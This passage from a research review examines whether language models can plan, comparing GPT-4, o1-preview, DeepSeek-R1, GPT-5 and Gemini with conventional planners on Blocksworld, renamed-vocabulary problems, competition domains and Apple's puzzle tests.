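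The group has a partial answer to this objection. A person who struggles with "craves" would presumably recover on learning that it means "is on top of". The group gave GPT-4 a complete dictionary of the renamed terms, suggested that it work the problem out in terms of blocks, and reminded it to translate the answer back. GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the renamed problems, against about 35% of the plain ones. Language models are generally good at translating between equivalent descriptions, so trouble understanding the strange words can't be the whole explanation.

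The weakest step is the last, which infers from a system's dependence on familiar words that it does not plan. A system might plan by drawing on what it has learned about hands and stacks, such as that a buried block is out of reach, and so consider fewer useless actions. Without the familiar words it would lose that help and do worse, even though it had been planning. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, describe what such tests measure as "joint symbolic interpretation and planning", so a low score could come from a failure in either.

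Other findings support the recall explanation more directly than the drop does. Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-4 was not reliably better at problems with shorter solutions, although a system that searched for a plan should find them easier. When they changed the solved example in InstructGPT-3's prompt, the model failed many problems it had previously solved. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a model trained on planning problems that scored 0% on renamed ones. The model tended to ignore the actions in the prompt and write those of ordinary Blocksworld, which is hard to explain except as recall.

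Feedback also helped GPT-4 much less on the renamed problems. In a 2023 experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 problems that GPT-4 had failed and had the validator send the errors it found back to the model, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 reached a correct plan for 41 of the plain problems but only 5 of the renamed ones. Together, these results make a good case that models of the GPT-4 generation relied on stored patterns in Blocksworld, but they do not show that every language model must.

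### o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1

Success on renamed problems is easier to interpret than failure. Because the words don't help, a model that solves most of these problems must be using the rules in some way, unless it has already learned the renamed version. The group tested o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini within about a week of their release, and added DeepSeek's R1 the following year. The table gives the number of problems each model solved out of 600 with no example in the prompt. Costs are what the developers charged.

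| Model | Plain | Mystery | New random names | Cost per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 0 (earlier set of names) | $1.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 0 | not reported | $0.44 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | not reported | not reported |
| o1-mini | 340 | 115 | 21 | $3.69 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 | $42.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 582 | 256 | not reported | $2.07 |

o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. R1 solved 97% and 42.6%, respectively. These results are unusually credible because the people who ran the tests had designed them to expose the limits of language models and had no stake in either company's success.

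The Mystery names had been public for some time, so o1-preview could have met them in training. To check, Valmeekam and colleagues generated new random strings as names and wrote the rules out in a more explicit format. o1-preview's score fell to 37.3%, still far above earlier models, which scored zero. Contamination and the difficulty of handling long random strings may each explain part of the fall, but the test cannot separate them. In October, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reported that o1-mini fell much further, to 3.5%. The paper also reported o1-preview's results on 200 Logistics problems, which involve moving packages by truck and airplane. The model solved 94% with the ordinary names and 52% with newly generated ones.

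If passing means solving more than half of the problems in both the plain and the renamed version, o1-preview is a borderline case. It passes by two percentage points on Logistics, where the renaming was new. On Blocksworld, it passes with the public Mystery names but fails with the new ones. R1 fails on the renamed Blocksworld problems, but its 256 correct plans are far too many to attribute to lucky guessing, since base models found between zero and five.

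In September 2024 the group guessed that o1 combined extra reinforcement learning with some new procedure at answer time, perhaps one that tried several lines of thought before choosing. R1, which writes a single stream of text, came fairly close to o1-preview's scores without such a procedure. A model can therefore solve a large share of renamed problems without a separate search procedure, whether or not o1 used one.

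The results still partly fit the overlap claim, because both models lost about half of their accuracy when only the names in the problems changed.

### Longer problems, impossible goals and cost

The group then made the problems harder without renaming anything. It gave o1-preview 110 Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks, which needed 20 to 40 steps. The model solved 26 of them (23.63%), and most of those needed fewer than 28 steps. The decline could reflect recall, since base models also break down on longer problems, but a system that plans within a fixed token budget would also fail when the problems outgrew the budget. The group suspected that the preview version had such a limit, because the number of hidden intermediate tokens levelled off as the problems grew. These problems are still small by the standards of planning competitions. The competition set that *Frontier Large Language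 Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) covers includes Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks.

o1-preview did worse on impossible problems than its score on ordinary ones would suggest. The group took 100 of the small problems and added a requirement that made the goal unachievable, such as C being on D while D is on C. In 27% of cases, the model correctly said that no plan existed. In 19% it returned an empty plan, which the group counted as wrong, and in the other 54% it gave a full plan that could not work. With random names, it recognized only 16% of the impossible problems and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. Earlier models had almost never called any problem impossible.

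These errors are more damaging than the failures on long problems because they depend little on how much search a problem requires. In Blocksworld, any arrangement can be reached from any other, so a goal is unachievable only if it contradicts itself. Seeing that two blocks cannot each be on top of the other takes no planning. The model also sometimes produced justifications for its wrong answers. One was that block A was on C because A was on B and B was on C, although the prompt defined the relation exactly.

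Each problem cost about 42 cents with o1-preview, compared with less than 2 cents with GPT-4, and the group spent $1,897.55 on its o1 experiments in less than a week. On average, o1-preview took 40 seconds for a plain problem and 111 seconds for one with random names. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every problem in about a quarter of a second on a personal computer, and it guarantees that its plans are correct. These are good reasons not to use o1-preview for Blocksworld, but they have no bearing on whether the model plans. The price objection weakened quickly, since R1 cost about 2 cents a problem.

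### What the group concluded in September 2024

Valmeekam and colleagues wrote that the base models' results on renamed problems showed "their essentially approximate retrieval nature", and that planning "cannot be generally and robustly solved by approximate retrieval alone". They described o1 as an "approximate reasoner" that was apparently "fundamentally different in nature" from earlier language models, and called its improvement on the benchmark "quantum". But they stressed that its gains were not robust and came with no guarantee of correctness. They suggested that it would often be cheaper and safer to have a language model translate a problem for a conventional planner, or to pair the model with an external verifier, as in their LLM-Modulo proposal.

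The result had already cast doubt on the claim that language models cannot plan by themselves. In 2023 the group had compared the models with human participants and concluded that the gap confirmed that "LLMs can't plan even in a simple common sense domain". The participants scored 78%, and o1-preview scored 97.8% on problems from the same set, without the example that the participants had seen. By the group's own comparison, o1-preview could plan in that domain.

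The group kept the claim by putting o1 in a new class, the large reasoning model, and using "LLMs" only for the older kind. It had some grounds for this, because OpenAI presented o1 as a new series and kept its methods secret. The distinction became harder to defend once R1, which has the architecture of an ordinary language model, achieved similar scores.

The group's standard for reasoning fits awkwardly with its description of o1 as an approximate reasoner. In 2023 the group wrote that reasoning should survive a change of names, but o1-preview's accuracy fell by 45 percentage points when the names changed, so by that standard it was not reasoning either. If o1-preview was an approximate reasoner anyway, then a model can reason to some degree and still do much worse on renamed problems, and the drop alone could not have shown that the base models did no reasoning. By April 2025 Kambhampati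 and colleagues had settled on a more cautious description of reasoning models as "better generators", which guess correctly more often than base models but still need something else to check their guesses.

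## Planning results of reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

o1-preview and R1 solved roughly half of PlanBench's small renamed problems. Two research groups have since tested newer reasoning models on far larger planning problems. In the broader of the two tests, the best of these models solved most of the problems, even after the researchers replaced every name with a random string.

### Eight competition domains

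Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp report the broader test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They are planning researchers with no obvious reason to favor language models, and Corrêa and Seipp helped write Scorpion Maidu, the strongest conventional planner in the comparison.

The evaluation used eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with 45 new problems in each, 360 in all, covering the same range of sizes as the competition's. Besides Blocksworld, the domains included Sokoban (pushing boxes onto marked squares), Miconic (running an elevator), Childsnack (serving sandwiches to children, some with allergies) and Rovers (coordinating vehicles on another planet). Each model received the rules and the problem in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems, along with two solved examples from other domains and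 a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each problem and no tools. Only after the model had finished did a plan validator called VAL check its answer, and any valid plan counted, however long.

The conventional planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. The table shows how many of the 360 problems each system solved.

| System | Ordinary names | Random names | Change |
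|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 | none |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 | none |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | none |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 11 more problems than Scorpion Maidu, with a single attempt at each, and its lead comes from half of the domains. The planners did better in Miconic, Rovers, Sokoban and Transport. Choosing the best of the three planners for each domain in hindsight would have solved 253 problems. So the word "rival" in the paper's title seems right, and the text's claim that Gemini "outperforms" the planners is a little strong. But a model does not have to beat a planner to show that it can plan, and many of these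 problems are hard. The longest valid plan from any model was GPT-5's 1,729-step solution to a Miconic problem.

Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 solved no problems. It could write only about 4,000 tokens at a time, which put the largest problems out of reach, but the set also includes Blocksworld problems with as few as five blocks. GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model released in April 2025, solved 20 problems with ordinary names and none with random ones. GPT-5, released that August, solved 205 with ordinary names and 152 with random ones. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training on reasoning problems is the likely cause of the improvement. That fits the results for R1 and o1-preview, but GPT-5 may also differ from GPT-4.1 in size and training data. Comparing R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture, would better isolate the effect of the training, but they did not test V3.

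### Recognizing a disguised domain

Google shows users some of the text that Gemini writes before it answers, so Corrêa and colleagues could look for signs that Gemini 3.1 Pro had recognized the disguised domains. The model identified Sokoban, for example, from rules about pushing things around a grid. It consistently identified four of the eight domains and never the other four.

| Domain | Best planner | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | Identified? |
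|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 | Yes |
| Childsnack | 31 | 44 | 40 | No |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 | 35 | No |
| Rovers | 34 | 16 | 15 | No |
| Spanner | 38 | 45 | 44 | No |

When the names changed, the model went from 141 solved problems to 134 in the domains it did not identify, with losses of 4, 1, 1 and 1, and from 104 to 97 in the domains it did identify. The net loss was seven in both groups. If the model had been relying on memories that it could reach only by recognizing the domain, it should have lost clearly more in the domains it failed to recognize. The numbers are small and the domains differ in difficulty, so this result is only suggestive.

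Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* that, according to Google's documentation, the visible text is only a high-level summary of what Gemini generates. The model may therefore have identified Miconic or Spanner in text that the summary left out and the check could not cover.

For the four identified domains, a proponent of approximate retrieval can say that the model recalled a known strategy. In Blocksworld, the model often followed the textbook strategy of putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up. This always works, and it avoids the interference between steps that Kambhampati considers the hard part of planning. Recalling a strategy fits easily with Chollet's version of the view, since he thinks models store procedures. It is harder to reconcile with Kambhampati's version,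 because the supposed retrieval worked nearly as well with random names.

Even with this strategy, the model has to work out from a scrambled list of facts which block is on which, keep track of every move and copy the random names correctly. Sokoban has no such simple strategy, because the player can push a box but not pull it back. The model did worse than all three planners there, as one would expect from the retrieval account, though it still solved a third of the problems.

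For the four other domains, a proponent of the approximate retrieval view has to say either that the model recognized them without showing it, or that their rules resemble something familiar. The second explanation is plausible for at least some of them. Miconic is a delivery problem with an elevator in place of a truck. Spanner and Childsnack plans repeat a short pattern of actions, and Corrêa and colleagues found that models do particularly well in such domains. The model did poorly in Rovers, where several vehicles have to share the work.

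On this account, the model reads unfamiliar rules written in random strings, finds a procedure that satisfies them and carries it out correctly, sometimes for hundreds of steps. A proponent of the retrieval view may still call this retrieval, but then the word no longer implies that the model will fail.

The remaining possibility is that Google trained Gemini on planning problems with scrambled names. Nobody outside the company can rule this out, but without specific evidence it is not a reason to discount the score.

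### Shortest plans and interleaved goals

Bohnet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, asked for more than a valid plan. They tested whether Google's Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest one. Their Blocksworld problems start with many towers, and the goal is to collect certain blocks into a new tower. In three of their four problem sets, no two goal blocks start in the same tower, and the shortest plan then has a length that anyone can calculate:

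C = Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(n − 1),

where depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of goal block b, the sum runs over all the goal blocks, and n is how many there are. Moving a covering block to the table takes two actions, and so does putting each goal block in place, except the lowest, which stays where it is. In one of their smaller problems, which has 50 blocks, the goal is to have block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16, so the shortest plan takes 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 actions.

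They then rewrote the problems as graph problems. The table became a root node, each tower a chain of nodes leading from it, and the hand a "transfer node" that can hold one node at a time. The rules are equivalent, but nothing in the wording suggests blocks or gravity. This disguises the problems less than random strings do, because words such as "leaf" and "detach" still describe what happens.

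The appendix of the paper gives these counts. LAMA is the same planner that Corrêa and colleagues used.

| Problem set | Problems | Gemini, Blocksworld: valid | Of these, shortest possible | Gemini, graph version: valid | LAMA: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal block under ever taller towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 14 | 2 |
| Ever more goal blocks, one per tower | 43 | 14 | 9 | 13 | 5 |
| Height, towers and goal blocks all growing | 33 | 16 | 16 | 14 | 7 |
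| Interleaved goals, two per tower | 50 | 18 | 5 | not reported | 10 |

Gemini solved between about a quarter and a half of the problems in each set. The main text gives a success rate of about 58% for both the second and the fourth set, but the appendix gives 33% and 36%. The appendix is probably right, since the text's figure of 21% for shortest plans in the second set agrees with 9 out of 43. The rates are low mostly because the problems are large, with some needing more than 1,000 actions. On the largest ones, Gemini's output tended to break down completely, and in one case it wrote 16 actions for a problem that needed 1,614.

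The model solved about as many problems in the graph version as in the stacking version, though it often solved a problem in one version and failed it in the other. Reliance on stacking vocabulary cannot explain results like these.

The interleaved set best supports the retrieval account. When the goal blocks sit in separate towers, they do not interfere with one another, so uncovering each block and adding it to the new tower produces the shortest plan without any search. In the interleaved set, each tower holds two goal blocks, and the shortest plan moves the upper one straight onto the new tower at the right moment. Gemini still found valid plans about as often, but only 5 of the 18 were the shortest possible, and the others were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. With eight and ten towers, LAMA found the shortest plans (84 and 106 actions), while Gemini's took 110 and 132. Gemini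 seems to have applied a good routine whether or not it was the best one. Bohnet and colleagues similarly write that the model falls back on a less efficient way of clearing the towers.

They also found that Gemini used about 47 intermediate tokens per step of the shortest plan, whatever the problem set, and they take this as evidence that it works through problems one step at a time. This steady rate does count against the idea that the model recalls whole plans. But a memorized routine carried out one step at a time would also produce it, and they accept in a footnote that they cannot rule out "just repetitive pattern application".

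The Google DeepMind researchers' comparison of Gemini with conventional planners deserves less weight. They were testing their own company's model, and they gave the planners 60 seconds per problem, while Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes. Some of the "computational hard walls" they describe may just reflect the time limit. The counts for Gemini are probably sound because VAL checked the plans mechanically. Corrêa and colleagues also independently found Gemini 3 Pro strong in Blocksworld, where it solved 35 of 45 problems with ordinary names and 39 with random ones.

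Bohnet and colleagues also credit models with valid plans for Blocksworld problems of up to 477 blocks and with plans of 1,194 steps, citing Corrêa and colleagues. In Corrêa and colleagues' appendix, 477 is the number of blocks in the largest test problem, and 1,194 is the length of the longest Blocksworld plan that LAMA found.

### Cost and guarantees

The planners in Corrêa and colleagues' test ran on one processor core and typically solved a problem in seconds, whereas R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept its score up when the names were random, but it wrote many more intermediate tokens, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536.

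Language models still can't guarantee that a plan works or that it is the shortest. Corrêa and colleagues say conventional planners still have a decisive advantage in finding shortest plans in general. Gemini's shortest plans in Blocksworld don't contradict this, because Bohnet and colleagues chose most of their problems so that the shortest plan would be easy to calculate.

Seipp wrote in 2026 that the best models now beat the strongest planners on several domains, but that using a language model as the planner is "still rarely the best choice". This was in the abstract of his invited talk at the *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs*, held at ICAPS, the main academic conference on automated planning. He prefers to have the model write parts of a planner, because this costs less and can preserve the guarantees. *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) describes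 a wider shift in the field in the same direction.

Kambhampati's group has given similar advice since 2024. The advice has held up well, but it no longer rests on the premise that models cannot plan.

### Planning subskills

Producing a plan takes several abilities, and a model's success rate does not show which of them it has. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,040 questions of eight kinds. Some are about what can happen next, such as which actions are possible now or what the state will be after one of them. Others are about the whole space of possibilities: whether a state can ever be reached, or which facts must become true at some point in any successful plan (called landmarks).

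Huang and colleagues fitted several statistical models to the answers. The one that fitted best, allowing for its complexity, gives each language model two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and each question two difficulties, b₁ and b₂. The probability of a correct answer is

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. If θ₁ is 2 points above the difficulty and θ₂ is 2 points below it, the probability is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 10%. Raising θ₁ by another 2 points brings it only to about 12%.

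The first ability roughly corresponds to following actions and their effects, and it improved with larger models and with intermediate tokens. The second corresponds to questions about what is reachable, and it barely improved. Giving the models files to record the states they had explored did not help either.

This may explain why o1-preview could produce plans but rarely noticed that a goal was impossible, since only the second task requires working out what can never happen. It also suggests that intermediate tokens help a model simulate actions more than consider the alternatives, which would fit Gemini's performance on interleaved goals. But Huang and colleagues tested only fairly small open models, with at most 27 billion parameters in the Qwen family, which they studied most closely, so nobody knows whether the same difference exists in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

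### Agents that act step by step

Developers often say that a model can plan once they put it in an agent, a program that lets the model call tools, observe the results and act again. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, tested this claim on 50 tasks in five domains. They described the tasks in ordinary English and checked every action against a hidden formal version. In one condition the model had to write a complete plan, and in the other it acted one step at a time and could ask to see the current state. In the step-by-step condition, an action that broke the rules ended the episode.

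The best combination, GPT-4o with a prompt to think step by step, solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks when it wrote out the plan first. The best agent, also built on GPT-4o, solved 40%. Acting step by step should never be harder, because an agent can write the whole plan before carrying it out. The agents failed largely because they checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions. Adding a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action, did not improve the success rate for any of the four models. Across both conditions, the models recognized an impossible task in 32 of 360 episodes.

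Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues deliberately tested base language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and a smaller version of each) and did not test agents built on reasoning models. Their results support the proponents' account of that generation, in particular the claim that self-criticism does not help. They wrote two of the five domains themselves, so no model can have seen them in training. Contrary to what the overlap claim predicts, these were not systematically harder than the three standard domains, though the researchers did not match the domains for difficulty.

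### Conflicting and missing evidence

Some recent results differ from those of Corrêa and colleagues. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports direct planning scores on 600 problems from the renamed version of PlanBench. Claude 4.6 solved 60.5% of them, more than o1-preview had. GPT-5.2 solved only 6.2%, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5 solving 12 of 45 renamed Blocksworld problems that were mostly much larger. The settings may explain GPT-5.2's score, since users can run the model with little or no reasoning and a score that low resembles a base model's. Either way, performance on renamed problems still varies widely across models and tests.

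Researchers do not appear to have published results on formal planning problems for any model released since mid-2026. *Plan-Bench* (2026), which is unrelated to PlanBench, tests planning from images. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 73.0% of its multi-step planning questions correctly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 43.9%, although Gemini had led the formal test. Strength in formal planning evidently does not carry over to planning problems that also require interpreting pictures.

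Kambhampati's group does not seem to have replied to Corrêa and colleagues or to Bohnet and colleagues. Some other researchers still assume the older view. In October 2026, Debnath and colleagues began their abstract by stating that language models "perform poorly on classical planning".

### Verdicts on the planning claims

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 does not generate executable plans on its own | Held |
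| Renaming greatly reduces GPT-4's accuracy | Held |
| Auto-regressive language models cannot improve their plans by self-criticism | Held for base models, untested for reasoning models |
| Auto-regressive language models cannot plan by themselves | Held only on a narrower reading |

GPT-4's PlanBench results support the two claims about it. Kambhampati's renaming test has since produced evidence of planning, a use he did not intend. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6% of its solved problems when the names changed, so by that test it is much closer to a planner than to the models he was describing.

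The critic experiment supports the proponents on self-criticism, but it covers only four base models and 50 tasks. Kambhampati and his colleagues had also made an exception for models trained on errors and how to correct them, which may well include reasoning models.

To refute the claim that models "cannot, by themselves" plan, a model must solve more than half of the problems, both with ordinary names and with changed ones. Gemini 3 Pro solved 65% and 56%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68% and 64%. They had no tools, the problems were new, and researchers outside Google checked the plans. GPT-5 (57% and 42%) and R1 (44% and 26%) fell short on the renamed problems, although these were far larger than the ones Kambhampati's group used. The only weakness in the Gemini evidence is that the claim covers only models that write a single stream of text, and Google has not disclosed whether Gemini does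 this or compares several attempts before answering. R1 certainly writes a single stream, and it missed the bar on both this test and PlanBench.

On the natural reading, the claim is very probably false. It still stands if "LLM" means a base language model, and the group's footnote about step-by-step training gives some support for reading it that way. That reading also fits the 2025 result for GPT-4.1, which still solved none of the renamed competition problems.

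The interpretation that planning requires guaranteed correctness has much less support. The group scored both models and human participants by whether their plans ran and reached the goal.

The claim that language models "cannot" plan is too strong even for base models when the actions have meaningful names. GPT-4o solved 31 of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' 40 solvable tasks, which used random names for objects but kept meaningful ones for actions.

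## Failures that persist on longer, rarer and reworded problems

The planning results counted strongly against the claim that language models cannot plan. The overlap claim makes a weaker prediction, which can hold even for a model that solves most test problems. If models answer by blending stored patterns, they should be less accurate on problems that are longer than the usual examples, are rare versions of common tasks, or have been reworded. Reasoning models have shown all three effects, though rewording now lowers the best models' accuracy only slightly.

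### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known test of performance on longer problems is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Apple. They used puzzles because they distrusted contest mathematics. Models had done worse on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination than on the 2024 one, although human contestants had done better, which suggested that the older problems had leaked into the training data. Puzzles can be made longer without changing their rules, and a simulator can check every move.

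In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces on a single line must swap places by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Blocks World is a version of the stacking problem from the planning tests.

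| Puzzle | Shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, N disks | 2ᴺ − 1 moves | From 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping, N pieces of each color | (N + 1)² − 1 moves | About 4 of each color (24 moves) |
| River Crossing, N pairs | 11 moves for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World, N blocks | Roughly proportional to N | By 30 blocks |

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, compared DeepSeek's R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at every puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt and no tools. A solution failed if it contained a single illegal move.

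On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning training did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. R1 and V3 share an architecture, so the difference between them probably comes from training. On large puzzles, every model scored close to zero. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, the reasoning models wrote fewer intermediate tokens, although most were far from their token limit.

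The number of moves did not predict which puzzle a model would fail. Claude almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, and went wrong as early as the fourth move. The River Crossing puzzle also has a much smaller space of possible solutions. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web, so they may rarely have appeared in training data. This explanation is close to Kambhampati's version of the overlap claim, and it is the paper's best evidence for the retrieval view. Claude may also have had trouble with the rule itself. In one extract from its intermediate tokens, for a puzzle with only two pairs, it found a violation where there was none.

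Shojaee and colleagues were most surprised that accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes when they put a solution algorithm in the prompt, because they thought the model then only had to carry out the steps. Critics replied that models already know the Tower of Hanoi algorithm, so the prompt added nothing new. Shojaee and colleagues answered by pointing to the same result in Checker Jumping, whose algorithm is less familiar. But the Checker Jumping algorithm in their appendix tries every legal move in turn and backs up at dead ends. A model that follows it still has to do the entire search, so the experiment does not show that models fail to execute a simple procedure.

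### Output limits and unsolvable puzzles

Lawsen published the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the same month, and credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its strongest point is that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted every failure to solve it against the models. They have since dropped those sizes, saying only that the puzzle's "dynamics shift considerably" there. They also note that most models already failed at three pairs, where a solution exists, so the error does not change their main result.

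Lawsen also argued that the models were running out of output tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, a full solution for N disks takes roughly 10 × (2ᴺ − 1) tokens. The limit of 64,000 tokens therefore allows a 12-disk solution (40,950 tokens) but not a 13-disk one (81,910). Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. However, the collapse came at around 8 disks, where a full solution takes only about 2,550 tokens.

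Lawsen accepts this and suggests that models cut their answers short by choice, citing an output in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. That may explain some of the failures, but not illegal moves early in the list. Shojaee and colleagues found that with 10 disks, the first illegal move typically came after about 100 of the 1,023 moves.

In a small experiment, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct, so the models can evidently produce the method. But Shojaee and colleagues point out that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a proponent of approximate retrieval would expect a model to reproduce one.

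### How small errors add up

If a solver gets each move right with probability p, and errors are independent, the probability of finishing n moves without an error is pⁿ. The 10-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves, so a solver that is right 99.9% of the time finishes it with probability

0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36.

The same formula gives these chances of finishing smaller and larger towers.

| Accuracy per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255) | 10 disks (1,023) | 15 disks (32,767) |
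|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% | practically 0 |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% | 4% |

The success rate can therefore collapse even if accuracy per move stays the same. R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts at 8 disks and collapsed at 9. A constant accuracy of 99.3% per move would give a success rate of about 17% at 8 disks and about 3% at 9, or less than one expected success in 25 attempts.

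Shojaee and colleagues considered a related objection, that the errors come from random token sampling. When they reran R1 so that it always chose its most probable token, it still collapsed, at 8 disks instead of 9. This rules out bad luck in sampling but not accumulated error, because a model's most probable token can also be wrong.

A constant error rate doesn't fit all the results. Claude's near-perfect record on 5 disks implies an accuracy of about 99.9% per move, whereas a first error around move 100 on 10 disks implies closer to 99%. Claude seems to have become less accurate per move as the puzzle grew. One possible reason is that, as readers pointed out to Lawsen, models go straight to the list of moves on large puzzles without writing out the position after each one. The retrieval account would suggest another reason, that worked solutions are presumably common online for small towers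 but not for large ones.

### Counting squares in a corridor

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of problem length in an even simpler setting. It reduced Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, to a corridor one square wide with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box between them. The correct answer is the same move repeated the right number of times. R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120B (an OpenAI model with public parameters) were given corridors of 5 to 100 squares in four orientations, with eight attempts at each.

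Accuracy fell steadily once a solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves, and all three models failed completely on the longest corridors. Shojaee and colleagues found that models wrote less as the problems grew, but Monti and colleagues did not. On long corridors the models often repeated the same passage until they reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

The corridor test requires no search, because there is only one sensible move at each step, although Monti and colleagues present it as a test of planning over many steps. They trace most errors to counting. The models misjudged the length of the corridor, and one extra move counted as a failure because the answer had to match exactly. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved a third of the full Sokoban problems in the planning competition set, all harder than a corridor, but those were given as formal descriptions rather than as drawings made of repeated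 symbols.

The experiment also shows a weakness in Kambhampati's advice to pair language models with conventional planners, because a planner can guarantee a plan only for the problem the model gives it. Monti and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini access to a planner, so that the model only had to describe the corridor in formal language. Accuracy improved modestly. Syntax errors caused only 7 of the 320 runs to fail, but the model often described a corridor of the wrong length, so the planner returned a correct plan for the wrong problem.

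### Newer models, and what a collapse can show

None of the models in these tests is among the strongest of 2026. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that the Apple results were wrong. He blamed a peculiarity in how developers had trained older models and said the problem is gone from GPT-5.5 onward. This is a claim about his own company's products, and the article gives no figures to support it. Bubeck said only that it would be interesting to revisit the results.

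Some independent evidence suggests that the limit has moved. In the planning tests, GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps. A model needs about 99.8% accuracy per step to have even a 5% chance of doing that, well above what Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed on 10 disks. But Gemini 3 Pro's output still broke down on the largest Blocksworld problems in late 2025 or later. Kambhampati, who calls this limit the "inference horizon", accepts that newer models have pushed it further.

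A model's collapse on long problems is weak evidence about how it works. A model that recalls whole solutions will fail at lengths its training text did not cover. A model that applies the right procedure but makes occasional mistakes will also fail once the mistakes add up, and so will a model that stops writing too early. In each case, accuracy starts high and drops to zero as problems get longer. The same ambiguity affects o1-preview's poor results on the larger Blocksworld problems.

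Telling these cases apart requires other evidence. Comparing puzzles that differ in familiarity helps, as it did with River Crossing, and so does identifying the kind of error the model makes. *LEAD* (2026), which uses the Tower of Hanoi and a checkers puzzle, puts the best strategy in the prompt and has the model write out the state after every move. Testers can then distinguish a badly chosen move from a correct move whose result the model recorded wrongly. Only the first kind of error suggests that the model lacks the procedure.

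A collapse on longer problems shows that a model is unreliable. A short program can solve the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks, but the models in Apple's test failed beyond about eight or nine. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory published similar results, told Quanta that people want a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls it reasoning. This is a serious practical objection, but it is separate from the claim that the models only retrieve.

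### Rarer answers and rarer tasks

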